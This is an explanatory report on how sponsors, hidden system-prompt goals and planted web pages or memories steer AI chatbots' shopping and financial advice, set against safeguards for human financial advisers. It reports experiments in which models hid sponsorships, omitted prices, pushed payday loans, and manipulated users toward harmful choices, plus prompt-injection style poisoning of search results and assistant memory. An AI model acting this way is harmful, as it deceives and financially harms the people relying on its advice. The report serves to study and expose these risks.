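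Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rates for five of the newer models varied widely:

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

In the experiment, one sentence in a prompt that customers never see was enough to more than double the price of many recommendations, so a company would have to do little to produce this behaviour. The rates do not describe any live product, though. The researchers wrote prompts that encouraged the behaviour, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table. OpenAI also says that ads play no part in ChatGPT's answers.

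Whether the models were wrong to comply is debatable. A booking site is entitled to promote its partners, and a human sales assistant with the same instructions would probably follow them. But the sales assistant's customers would know they were in a shop, whereas people tend to expect neutral advice from a chatbot.

A company that wanted to protect its customers could not rely on a simple instruction either, and would need to test each model separately. When the researchers told models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, though they rarely stopped entirely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

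### Who gets the expensive flight

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The prompt gave well-off customers jobs such as neurosurgeon or senior lawyer, and poorer ones jobs such as warehouse or fast-food worker. When models reasoned before answering, the rate for well-off customers rose by about 17 points, while the rate for poorer ones did not clearly change.

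The models may have treated money as mattering less to people who have more of it. Wu and colleagues use the same idea in their analysis, which measures the cost of a ticket as its price divided by the customer's wealth. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000, but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000. On that measure, the models did less harm when they steered the richer customer, though few people would want a travel agent to quote them prices based on their job.

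Wealth may not fully explain the difference, because the customers also had different reasons for travelling. The well-off customers were going to a concert or to see friends, while the poorer ones were mostly dealing with an emergency at work or in the family. A model might have steered people less when they were in trouble, whatever their income.

Maier and colleagues repeated part of this work and found that the customer's wealth affected the recommendations of GPT-3.5, an old model, far more than the site's profit did. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by no more than 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. Most of that change came between $500 and $5,000, and a customer with $500 could not have paid for the sponsored flight. The model's recommendations may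 therefore have depended more on whether the customer could pay than on how much the price would hurt them.

### What the models leave out

In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, the customer asked to book the cheaper flight by name. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned the sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 81 to 94% of cases, depending on the customer and on whether it reasoned first. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops. Models misled customers mainly by omission. When they mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price in 21% of cases on average and its sponsorship in 65%.

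Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the sponsored flight less often than the other models in the table, and it rarely described that flight more favourably than the one the customer wanted. But when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

The disclosure figures are less certain than they look. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the replies, and Maier and colleagues found that such judgements depend heavily on which model does the judging. When three models graded the same 1,000 replies from Maier and colleagues' own trials, the proportion judged to hide a sponsorship was 5%, 33% or 34%, depending on the model. The system prompts also included no instruction to disclose sponsorships, and a real booking site might display a label next to the chat.

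### Loans for people short of money

The most worrying result concerns payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due within weeks. If a lender charges $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, someone who borrows $300 owes $345 at the end. If they can't repay and have to extend the loan five times, the fees total $270.

Wu and colleagues told ten models to promote two payday lenders, but only when "necessary for the user's benefit". A user then described a money problem, such as being a few hundred dollars short on rent, and asked what to do. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of replies. Each of the other nine did so in at least 60%, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen-3 Next reached 100% when they answered with little or no reasoning.

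The loan experiment is stronger evidence of bad judgement than the flight experiment, because the instruction let the models stay silent whenever a loan would not help. Claude's result also shows that models can refuse.

Maier and colleagues found even higher rates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted a payday loan in all 200 trials, and ten models that anyone can download did so in 958 of 1,000. But the researchers counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so even a warning against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They read 30 replies and concluded that such errors affected fewer than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to show this, because if the error rate were 5%, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about one time in five.

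### What steering does to buyers

A biased recommendation does harm only if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 US ebook readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose one in five books to be "sponsored", so readers unaffected by promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

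| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

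Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The detection score is the average across participants.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not reliably change what people chose. Instructing the chatbot to persuade them did, and this worked about equally well with all five models. These results are fairly reassuring about advertising that doesn't alter the model's wording, since a chatbot that only shows sponsored products first seems to sell them little better than a search page does.

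Few people noticed the persuasion. Without a label, 22% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did could usually tell which books it had favoured. Persuasion was weaker when hidden, but it still led about 41% of people to a sponsored book, and only 15% of them sensed any bias.

The models rarely lied. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about the others, tied it to the reader's stated tastes, and described the alternatives flatly or with warnings. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the alternatives, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics. The effect of praise is hard to measure because nearly every conversation contained lavish praise.

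After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1 point in the search group, where the change could be due to chance.

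Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, because most people who had kept their book still wanted it, but the evidence is thin. Most participants had preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have cared much about their choice. Of those who had kept the book, about one in seven changed their minds. The sponsored books were also chosen at random and were no worse than the rest, so people had little reason to feel cheated. Someone who found out that a chatbot had steered them into a pension with higher fees would have more reason to regret it.

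Weak preferences probably also made people easier to steer. In the donation experiment described earlier, people's initial preferences strongly predicted their final choices. A chatbot might therefore have less influence over whether someone buys a house than over which of several similar mortgages they choose.

### What a label can tell a buyer

Regulators usually respond to hidden advertising by requiring disclosure. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the share of people who chose one by 5.7 points. The margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a reduction of about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tested the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled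 one, with a new group of people.

A label should matter a great deal to someone who knows how to use it. Suppose a chatbot compares five pension funds and, left alone, would pick the best one 60% of the time. One fund is a sponsor, and it is no more likely than the others to be the best. In half of all conversations the chatbot recommends the sponsor regardless, and in the other half it gives its honest pick. It will then recommend the sponsored fund 60% of the time, because its honest pick will sometimes be the sponsor too. The probability that the sponsored fund is the best, given that the chatbot recommends it, is:

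(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.27

When the chatbot recommends one of the other four funds, it is still right 60% of the time. A reader who sees the "sponsored" label should therefore lower their confidence from 60% to 27%, not much better than choosing at random. But they can work this out only if they know how often the chatbot favours its sponsor, which the label doesn't show.

Labels are also weak because each marks one product, while a persuasive model changes how it describes the others too. Kendrick might discount the praise for a sponsored broker and still believe a needless warning about its rival. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments, which would explain why detection was so low even with the labels on screen.

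Labels work better for ads that are separate from the answer, because readers can skip those ads without missing any of the answer. If a sponsor can influence the answer itself, readers need to know what instructions the model received. Salvi and colleagues propose that companies separate recommendations from commercial aims, let independent auditors inspect system prompts, and accept limits on the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use, but they did not test these ideas. If OpenAI's design works as the company describes, it does separate recommendations from commercial aims. Sponsored Agents are closer to the labeled persuasive chatbot, except that users know from the start which business they are talking to.

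OpenAI reported in March that ads had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Trust would hold steady if the ads were harmless, but also if they steered ChatGPT's answers without users noticing, so steady trust can't show that the answers are unbiased.

### Asking for a table

Users can sometimes undo a sponsor's influence. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with twelve models, ten that anyone can download and two from OpenAI, and added one short request to the customer's message.

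| What the customer added | Sponsored flight, ten downloadable models | Sponsored flight, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

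Asking for a table reduced sponsored recommendations whichever model graded the replies. Depending on the grader, the ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47 to 71% of the time with nothing added to the prompt, but only 1 to 2% of the time when the customer asked for a table. With GPT-4o, asking for a table also worked better than a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer; that instruction lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

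The table may not be the main reason this worked, though. The same request told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule alone worked nearly as well. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule. By giving the rule, the customer had in effect already decided how to choose, which left the sponsor little to influence.

That is harder to do with a financial product. Flights on similar schedules differ mainly in price, but pensions also differ in fees, risk and exit charges. A customer who doesn't know about exit charges won't ask for a column showing them. The model in the experiment was also given both flights. A chatbot that searches for products itself could leave a good one out of the table, or include false information that outsiders had planted on the web.

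Maier and colleagues argue that tables can't protect people from payday loans, because people in financial distress can't shop around. They did not test this, and it may be too pessimistic. A tenant who asked for a list of every way to cover the rent, with the total cost of each, might see that asking the landlord for two more weeks costs less than a loan. But few people who need money by Friday will think to ask for such a list, and those who don't suspect that a sponsor is influencing the advice have no particular reason to. Their protection depends mostly on the company that runs the chatbot and on models that won't promote such loans.

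### The case for advertising

The main argument for ads is that they fund free access for people who can't or won't pay. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, and estimates from early 2025 put the share who paid at about 5%. Benji Shomair, who runs OpenAI's efforts to earn money from ChatGPT, told an industry conference that the company has to build an ad business to make the technology available to everyone. Many people who ask a chatbot about money can't afford a human adviser, and for them a free chatbot with ads may be much better than no advice.

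Advertising can also help people find products they would otherwise miss. OpenAI argues that ads help small businesses and new brands compete. The argument has some force because models tend to recommend well-known brands. A labelled ad for a cheap but little-known index fund could correct that bias in the answer above it.

So far, ads can have paid for only a small part of free access. At the end of August, ads were bringing in $1 billion a year from more than a billion weekly users, or less than a dollar per user, while a Go subscription costs $96 a year. Ad revenue per user will probably rise as OpenAI shows ads in more countries and adds formats. But the gap between ad and subscription revenue per user also gives the company a reason to make ads more effective, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment the effective method was to have the model itself promote the products.

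Wu and colleagues warn that ads may make a chatbot worth much less to its users. How much less depends on the kind of advertising. Skipping a labelled ad below an answer takes a second or two, but a traveller who followed one sponsored recommendation at the prices in Wu and colleagues' experiment would pay about $750 extra, enough for nearly eight years of a Go subscription.

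## Manipulation: hidden goals and planted content

A company can give its chatbot a goal that users can't see, such as favouring a sponsor. Outsiders can also influence the chatbot's advice, even when it has no hidden goal, by writing the pages it reads.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation changes what people believe or do by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, whereas honest persuasion offers them facts and reasons that they can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) bases its definition partly on the work of the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation puts someone into a "faulty mental state". The fault can be a false belief, fear out of proportion to the danger, or too much attention to something unimportant.

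Suppose David Kendrick asks a chatbot to compare two brokers for his Roth IRA. It correctly tells him that one charges no account fee, which would save him $30 a year. It doesn't mention that this broker's funds cost half a percentage point more, or $250 a year on a balance of $50,000. Kendrick may believe nothing false, but he gives the account fee far too much weight. In Noggle's view, deliberately leading him to do this is manipulation, even though every sentence is true. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulators who concentrate on factual accuracy can miss this kind of influence.

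If a friend forgot to mention the fund costs, Kendrick would be left with the same wrong impression, but the friend wouldn't have manipulated him. When a chatbot leaves them out, the omission might serve the company that wrote the system prompt, a broker that wrote a web page, or nobody. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries had a more positive slant. An unintended slant is a bias, like the flattery models learn in training. Buyers may lose as much from bias as from manipulation, but a manipulator will look for another method when one stops working.

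### An assistant with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants, all based on GPT-4o. One was neutral, one had a hidden goal, and one had the same kind of goal plus a list of manipulative tactics from psychology. Some participants chose among products, such as fitness trackers or weight-loss medicines. Others chose how to handle emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend.

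Each problem had one best option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a likely scam, an over-budget product, and a low-priced product with continuing fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems were avoidance, venting and self-blame. The hidden goal was to steer the participant to a particular harmful option. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

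| Assistant | Purchases: switched to a harmful option | Purchases: switched to the best option | Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | Emotional problems: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal doubled the rate of harmful switches for purchases, from 28.3% to 61.4%, and tripled it for emotional problems. The paper's abstract instead gives 35.8% and 62.3% for purchases, which would make that effect somewhat smaller. The list of tactics had no additional effect.

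Sabour and colleagues' test shows that a capable model doesn't need a list of manipulation tactics to cause harm once someone has asked it to exploit people. They conclude that a hidden goal is enough, but the test doesn't quite show this. Even the assistant without the list had the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy.

Few people noticed the manipulation. Among those making purchases, 13% of the hidden-goal group and 29% of the tactics group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with nobody in the neutral group. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%, compared with 2.5% in the neutral group. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Still, at least three-quarters of every group called their assistant helpful.

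The choices were also imaginary. Participants played a person with a fixed budget and needs, spent no money, and chose among unnamed products they couldn't look up. People are probably more careful with their own savings.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and came closer to isolating the effect of a hidden goal. Participants gave their view on an investment, a health supplement or a public policy before and after reading cards or talking to Gemini 3 Pro. A third read cards that mostly favoured one side. Another third talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal of promoting that side but also had instructions not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The rest talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

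The paper's raw counts show how many of the people who had leaned the other way switched to the promoted side:

| Subject | One-sided cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On investments and policy, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did, and the tactics made no reliable difference. On supplements, only the chatbot with tactics beat the cards. The tactics also helped strengthen the views of people who already leaned towards the promoted investment. The weaker results on health may be due to the model's safety training, or to the cards, which looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive.

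Some participants acted on their new views. Those in the investment test could keep a bonus of about a dollar or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen. About 60% staked some of it after talking to either chatbot, compared with 52% after reading the cards.

The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, using another AI as the judge. The judge flagged them in 30% of replies from the version told to use them and in 9% from the version given only a goal, yet the two versions changed nearly the same share of people's minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, perhaps because people resented them. These counts are rough, since the judge was right only 57% of the time on a set of hard cases.

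People did not see the investment chatbots as biased. They rated them about 3.5 out of 5 on average for being balanced and objective, although each chatbot's task was to promote one fund. The health chatbots got about 2.5.

The study has no honest chatbot for comparison. The cards were one-sided too, so the results show that a one-sided conversation can be more persuasive than a one-sided leaflet. Some people who switched may have learned something useful about the funds, and neither fund was clearly the wrong choice. Sabour and colleagues included a neutral assistant and clearly harmful options, but tested far fewer people. Their results and DeepMind's make it likely that a hidden goal can shift small decisions about money without elaborate tactics, and Salvi and colleagues found a similar effect with sponsored books. None of these experiments tested a decision as large as a pension or a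 mortgage.

### Pages written for an AI to read

Even when an AI provider has no hidden goals, its assistant's advice can serve someone else's. When a user asks for the best air purifier, an assistant with web search retrieves some pages and gives their text to the model with the question. Manufacturers, shops and paid reviewers wrote some of those pages, and the text may not reveal who paid for it. Anyone who would profit from a recommendation has a reason to write pages that influence the assistant's answers, which marketers call generative engine optimisation. Much of it is harmless, such as stating clearly how much a product weighs.

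*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) measured how often fake reviews lead AI models to recommend an invented brand. Luo and Chen collected real search results for 225 products and replaced the most prominent brand in some of the pages with an invented one. When they changed only the top result, the 12 models they tested recommended the invented brand 2 to 27% of the time, depending on the model. When they changed the top three, the range was 13 to 74%, with an average of 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, so larger models were not always safer.

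Models were harder to manipulate in markets they already had information about. With three altered pages, they recommended the invented brand in 23% of cases for phones and computers but in 82% for places to eat. People looking for a local restaurant, or perhaps a local financial adviser, are therefore more exposed to this manipulation than people choosing a phone.

These rates apply once the fake pages have reached the top of the search results. Luo and Chen show that this could happen, since in more than half of their searches the top result came from a forum, blog or similar site where anyone can post. They also describe a March 2026 Chinese television investigation that exposed businesses that could get a fake brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours. But the experiment included no human readers, and a shopper who found the same unknown phone praised in all three top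 results might believe the praise too.

Wording alone can change which product an AI recommends. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product page. The versions described the same product, with prices differing by at most 0.2% either way. When the researchers gave the page addresses to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, pages rewritten by the most successful method ranked first for 66 to 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected if wording made no difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, usually ranked those pages last. This shows that not every model favors this kind of writing, although the researchers don't know why Claude differed. They had also refined the winning method using ChatGPT's own rankings, so the results show what a determined seller might achieve.

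Steering a user toward a worse product does more harm than steering them among identical ones, where they lose nothing. *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the promotion of worse products with 600 requests for items such as baby monitors and office chairs, rewriting one seller's page and leaving all the other sources truthful. The table shows how often the worse product reached the model's top three.

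| Model | Truthful seller's page | Misleading page | Misleading page, with a check of each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8% | 78% | 39% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 13% | 91% | 73% |

The check made the model list the evidence for and against important claims before ranking anything. It was the best of five defences, but the inferior product was still far more successful than with a truthful page. With the misleading page and no defence, Gemma's first choice broke one of the user's firm requirements 76% of the time, up from 17%.

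These are fairly small models that anyone can download, and the inferior product was already on the shortlist. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did little better, as its rate rose from 5% to 73%. One-sided comparisons, like the one Kendrick got, were among the most effective pages. Another defence was to tell the model to ignore any instructions it found in a page, but this hardly helped, because the misleading evidence was still there.

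Planted instructions can affect later conversations if they reach an assistant's memory, where it stores facts and preferences. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to have assistants remember them as trusted sources. The companies were real businesses, some of them in health and finance, and they hid the instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and that some attempts no longer work, but it didn't measure how many recommendations changed. Most assistants let users view their stored memories and delete any they don't recognise.

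### When nobody reads the advice

A person can reject a bad recommendation, but an agent that buys or invests for its user may act on one before anyone sees it. How much protection this removes depends on how well people spot bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who consulted the chatbot followed 80% of its wrong answers. If shoppers were equally trusting, 100 bad recommendations would lead to 80 bad purchases if a person reviewed them first and 100 if the agent bought without review. Review would prevent more bad purchases when the mistake is obvious to the user, such as choosing a baby monitor that lacks the one feature a parent asked for.

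Small risks also add up over many purchases. If each purchase an agent made had an independent 2% chance of being affected by planted content, the chance of at least one bad purchase in 50 would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Most of those mistakes might cost a few dollars, but an investing agent could move a person's whole savings in one transaction.

Agents may also be easier to sway than the people they replace. *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI agents responded much more strongly than people to minor changes in how options were presented. Agents also make mistakes without outside influence. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. A user who sees only the final purchase can't easily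 tell such an error from manipulation by a dishonest seller.

Honest labels can help an agent. The models that Allouah and colleagues tested were less likely to choose products marked "sponsored", but more likely to choose ones the shop endorsed. However, agents increasingly get information from online tools built for them, where labels are rare. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined about 101,000 openly accessible servers offering these tools and found evidence of advertising on only 0.57% of them. Of the 6,499 ads collected, 9% had an explicit sponsorship label, and about two-thirds of the links hid where they led. Many of the ads were links that earn the tool's operator a commission, which doesn't prove that the operator changed the results. Even when an ad is labelled, the user learns this only if the model passes the label on.

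### What is new

Sellers have long paid for favourable reviews and filled the web with pages designed to climb search rankings. Fake reviews aimed at chatbots still depend on these ranking tactics because they work mainly when a search engine ranks them highly. Microsoft compares planted memories to adware, software that keeps showing people ads without their clear consent. A planted memory is harder to notice than adware's pop-ups because it can influence advice without leaving any sign in the answer.

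Chatbots also make it harder to tell where a claim comes from. A search page lists several sites by name, so a reader can discount praise from the seller's own blog. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. A seller's claim can therefore reach the user as the chatbot's own opinion. Repeating a question could also lead to a different recommendation, so one surprising answer is poor evidence of manipulation.

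Asking a second chatbot helps more against planted pages than against errors that models share from training. In the same audit, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of the websites they displayed when answering the same question, so a fake review that reached one would often have missed the other.

An assistant can also compare a seller's claim with ten other pages in seconds, which few shoppers would bother to do. But telling it to be careful isn't enough to make it do this. When Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical of what they read, the six closed commercial models recommended the fake brand 24 percentage points more often on average.

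## How human advisers and institutions earn trust, and how AI compares

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually have to spot hidden sponsors and planted reviews on their own. Clients of financial advisers, doctors and lawyers have more help, because licensing bodies, courts and regulators can check the professionals' work and punish bad advice. These institutions let people trust advice they can't judge themselves. Economists have tested how well these safeguards work for financial advice, and human advisers did poorly enough that matching them would be a modest achievement for AI.

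### What each safeguard does

Licensing bodies examine advisers before they practise, which screens out those who don't know the basics. They can also bar advisers later, and the threat of losing a career deters serious abuse. Licensing does much less to stop a qualified adviser from recommending an overpriced fund, since that may break no rule.

A fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put the client's interests ahead of one's own, deals with that problem more directly. Suppose two funds both suit a client, but one pays the adviser $200 in commission and the other pays $1,000. Reuter and Schoar (2024), in *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, explain that US brokers historically only had to recommend something suitable, so they could choose the fund that paid them more. Registered investment advisers have a fiduciary duty and could not choose a fund for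 the extra $800. Since 2020, brokers have had to meet a stricter "best interest" standard.

Liability compensates clients for some bad advice and gives advisers a reason not to give it. Suppose an adviser can earn an extra $5,000 by selling a bad product but would owe $40,000 if the client sued and won. The threat outweighs the gain only if the chance of having to pay is above 12.5%. A client who never realises the product was bad won't sue, so liability deters unauthorised trades, which show up on a statement, better than it deters high fees, which slowly reduce a pension.

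Complaints bodies, such as an ombudsman or a medical board, are cheaper for clients than a court. They can also spot a professional who attracts repeated complaints, whereas each client knows only about their own.

Confidentiality makes good advice easier to give, though it doesn't detect bad advice. A client who knows that their lawyer can't repeat what they say is more likely to mention undeclared income that would change the advice. Chatbot users generally have no comparable legal protection, and OpenAI already uses some people's past chats to choose their ads.

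Reputation and competition work only if clients can recognise quality, which is hard when the results of a pension decision arrive late. Reuter and Schoar point out that if clients can't tell good advice from bad, the market may not reward advisers for giving better advice. In a statement to the US Congress, Schoar said that honest advisers may then struggle to compete with those who exaggerate what their products can do.

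Good advice can also lead clients to trust an adviser too much. In an Australian experiment that Reuter and Schoar describe, clients were more likely to follow an adviser's conflicted advice later if the adviser had given them good advice on an easy topic at a first meeting. People who test a chatbot on simple questions and then trust it with hard ones run a similar risk.

### Sending in mystery clients

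In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to visit US advisers and pose as customers seeking investment help. Each visitor described a randomly assigned portfolio. Some portfolios contained a mistake that the adviser could earn money by correcting, and others contained one that already earned advisers money.

| What the visitor held | Was it good for the client? | Did it suit the adviser? | How advisers tended to respond |
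|---|---|---|---|
| Only shares in their employer | No | No, because moving the money would earn fees | Corrected the mistake |
| Funds that had recently done well, with frequent switching | No | Yes, because each switch could earn fees | Encouraged it |
| A diversified mix of cheap index funds | Yes | No, because the fees were low | Suggested more expensive, actively managed funds |

A fourth group held bank deposits and asked how to take more risk for a higher return.

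Incompetence alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. Advisers corrected mistakes when they stood to earn money from it, so they could recognise at least some of them, and they gave useful advice when their interests matched the client's. They did the most damage to visitors who already had a good portfolio. The audit covers only recommendations to new customers, so it can't show what a client gains or loses over a long relationship. It also predates tighter rules in several countries.

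Women may get worse advice than men from human advisers. Reuter and Schoar report that the conflicts in this audit seemed more severe for female visitors. In a later audit in Hong Kong, advisers told women to buy individual shares and to avoid diversifying abroad. GPT-5.2 also gave women different investment advice, and switching from a chatbot to a human would not reliably remove the bias.

### Advisers who believe their own advice

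How advisers invest their own money seems a good test of their sincerity. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, used Canadian data to run this test and found that advisers mostly invested as they told their clients to. Advisers and clients both traded often, bought funds that had recently risen, preferred expensive actively managed funds and diversified too little.

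A 2018 version of the paper by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero uses records from two firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept a personal portfolio with their firm. Clients' funds charged an average of 2.36% a year, and the advisers' own funds charged 2.43%. After costs, both groups did about 3 percentage points a year worse than passive benchmarks, which track the market. Fees therefore account for most of the shortfall.

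Advisers who bought bad funds for themselves kept investing the same way after leaving the industry, when they had nobody to persuade. This suggests they weren't buying the funds as a sales tactic. The average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios.

If advisers are sincerely wrong, a duty of loyalty won't do much to improve their advice, because they already think they are being loyal. Better training might improve it. Linnainmaa and colleagues don't rule out conflicts of interest, though. The two firms they studied handled only about 5% of the money in their part of the Canadian market, and advisory firms elsewhere might profit by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds.

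Canadian data also cast doubt on how much advisers tailor their advice to each client. Reuter and Schoar describe a study by Foerster and colleagues of more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients, in which the adviser's identity explained far more about a client's portfolio than the client's age, income, wealth and risk tolerance did. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raised the share of a client's money in risky assets by 20 percentage points. The result was similar for clients who were forced to change advisers, so it doesn't just reflect cautious people choosing cautious advisers.

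### How misconduct survives a public record

Some advisers also break the rules. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) found that 7% of US advisers had a misconduct record, and that the share was above 15% at some of the largest firms. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. The data covered about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015 and came from BrokerCheck, a free public database in which advisers must disclose customer complaints and disciplinary action.

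*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that about half of advisers lost their jobs within a year of misconduct, but about half of those found another job in the industry within a year. Roughly three-quarters of offenders were therefore still working as advisers the following year. Those who changed firms tended to join ones with more misconduct and milder punishments. The median settlement was $40,000.

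Past offenders were five times as likely to offend as similar advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time. Among advisers who regularly work with clients, about one in ten has a record. If the fivefold difference held across all of them, the share of new misconduct that came from people with a record would be:

(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.36

A client can therefore avoid a substantial part of the risk by spending a few minutes checking the database, but nearly two-thirds of new misconduct would come from advisers with clean records. The true rate of misconduct is probably higher than the records show, because clients can't complain about misconduct they don't notice. Some recorded settlements, though, may have been a cheap way to end weak claims.

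Matvos and Seru think misconduct survives because many clients don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. Misconduct was 19% more common in counties with below-average incomes and education. The records work least well for the people who need them most, and the same would probably be true of any public register of chatbot failures.

### Whether stricter rules help

Legal duties seem to improve advice. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) used differences between US states to study sales of deferred annuities, insurance products that savers pay into now for income later. Where brokers had a fiduciary duty, risk-adjusted returns were 0.25 percentage points a year higher, or $250 on savings of $100,000. The duty also reduced market entry among affected firms by 16%. According to Reuter and Schoar, an earlier version of the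 paper found no fall in the number of annuities sold, which suggests that clients could mostly do without the advice of the firms that stayed away. In simulations by Bhattacharya and colleagues, advice kept improving as the duty became stricter.

The US Department of Labor's 2016 fiduciary rule for retirement advice had an effect even though an appeals court overturned it in 2018. InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities* describes a study in which sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by 43% more than sales of low-cost ones. Investors' average expenses fell by 10%, and risk-adjusted returns rose by 0.92 percentage points.

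A duty also needs somebody to enforce it. In 2012 the United States moved most mid-sized advisory firms from federal to state supervision, leaving their fiduciary duty unchanged. Reuter and Schoar report that yearly complaint rates at these firms rose by 30 to 40% of the average, and by more in states whose regulators had fewer resources. Disclosure rules can fail if advisers can avoid them. When India made life insurance agents disclose their commissions on some products, the agents began recommending others.

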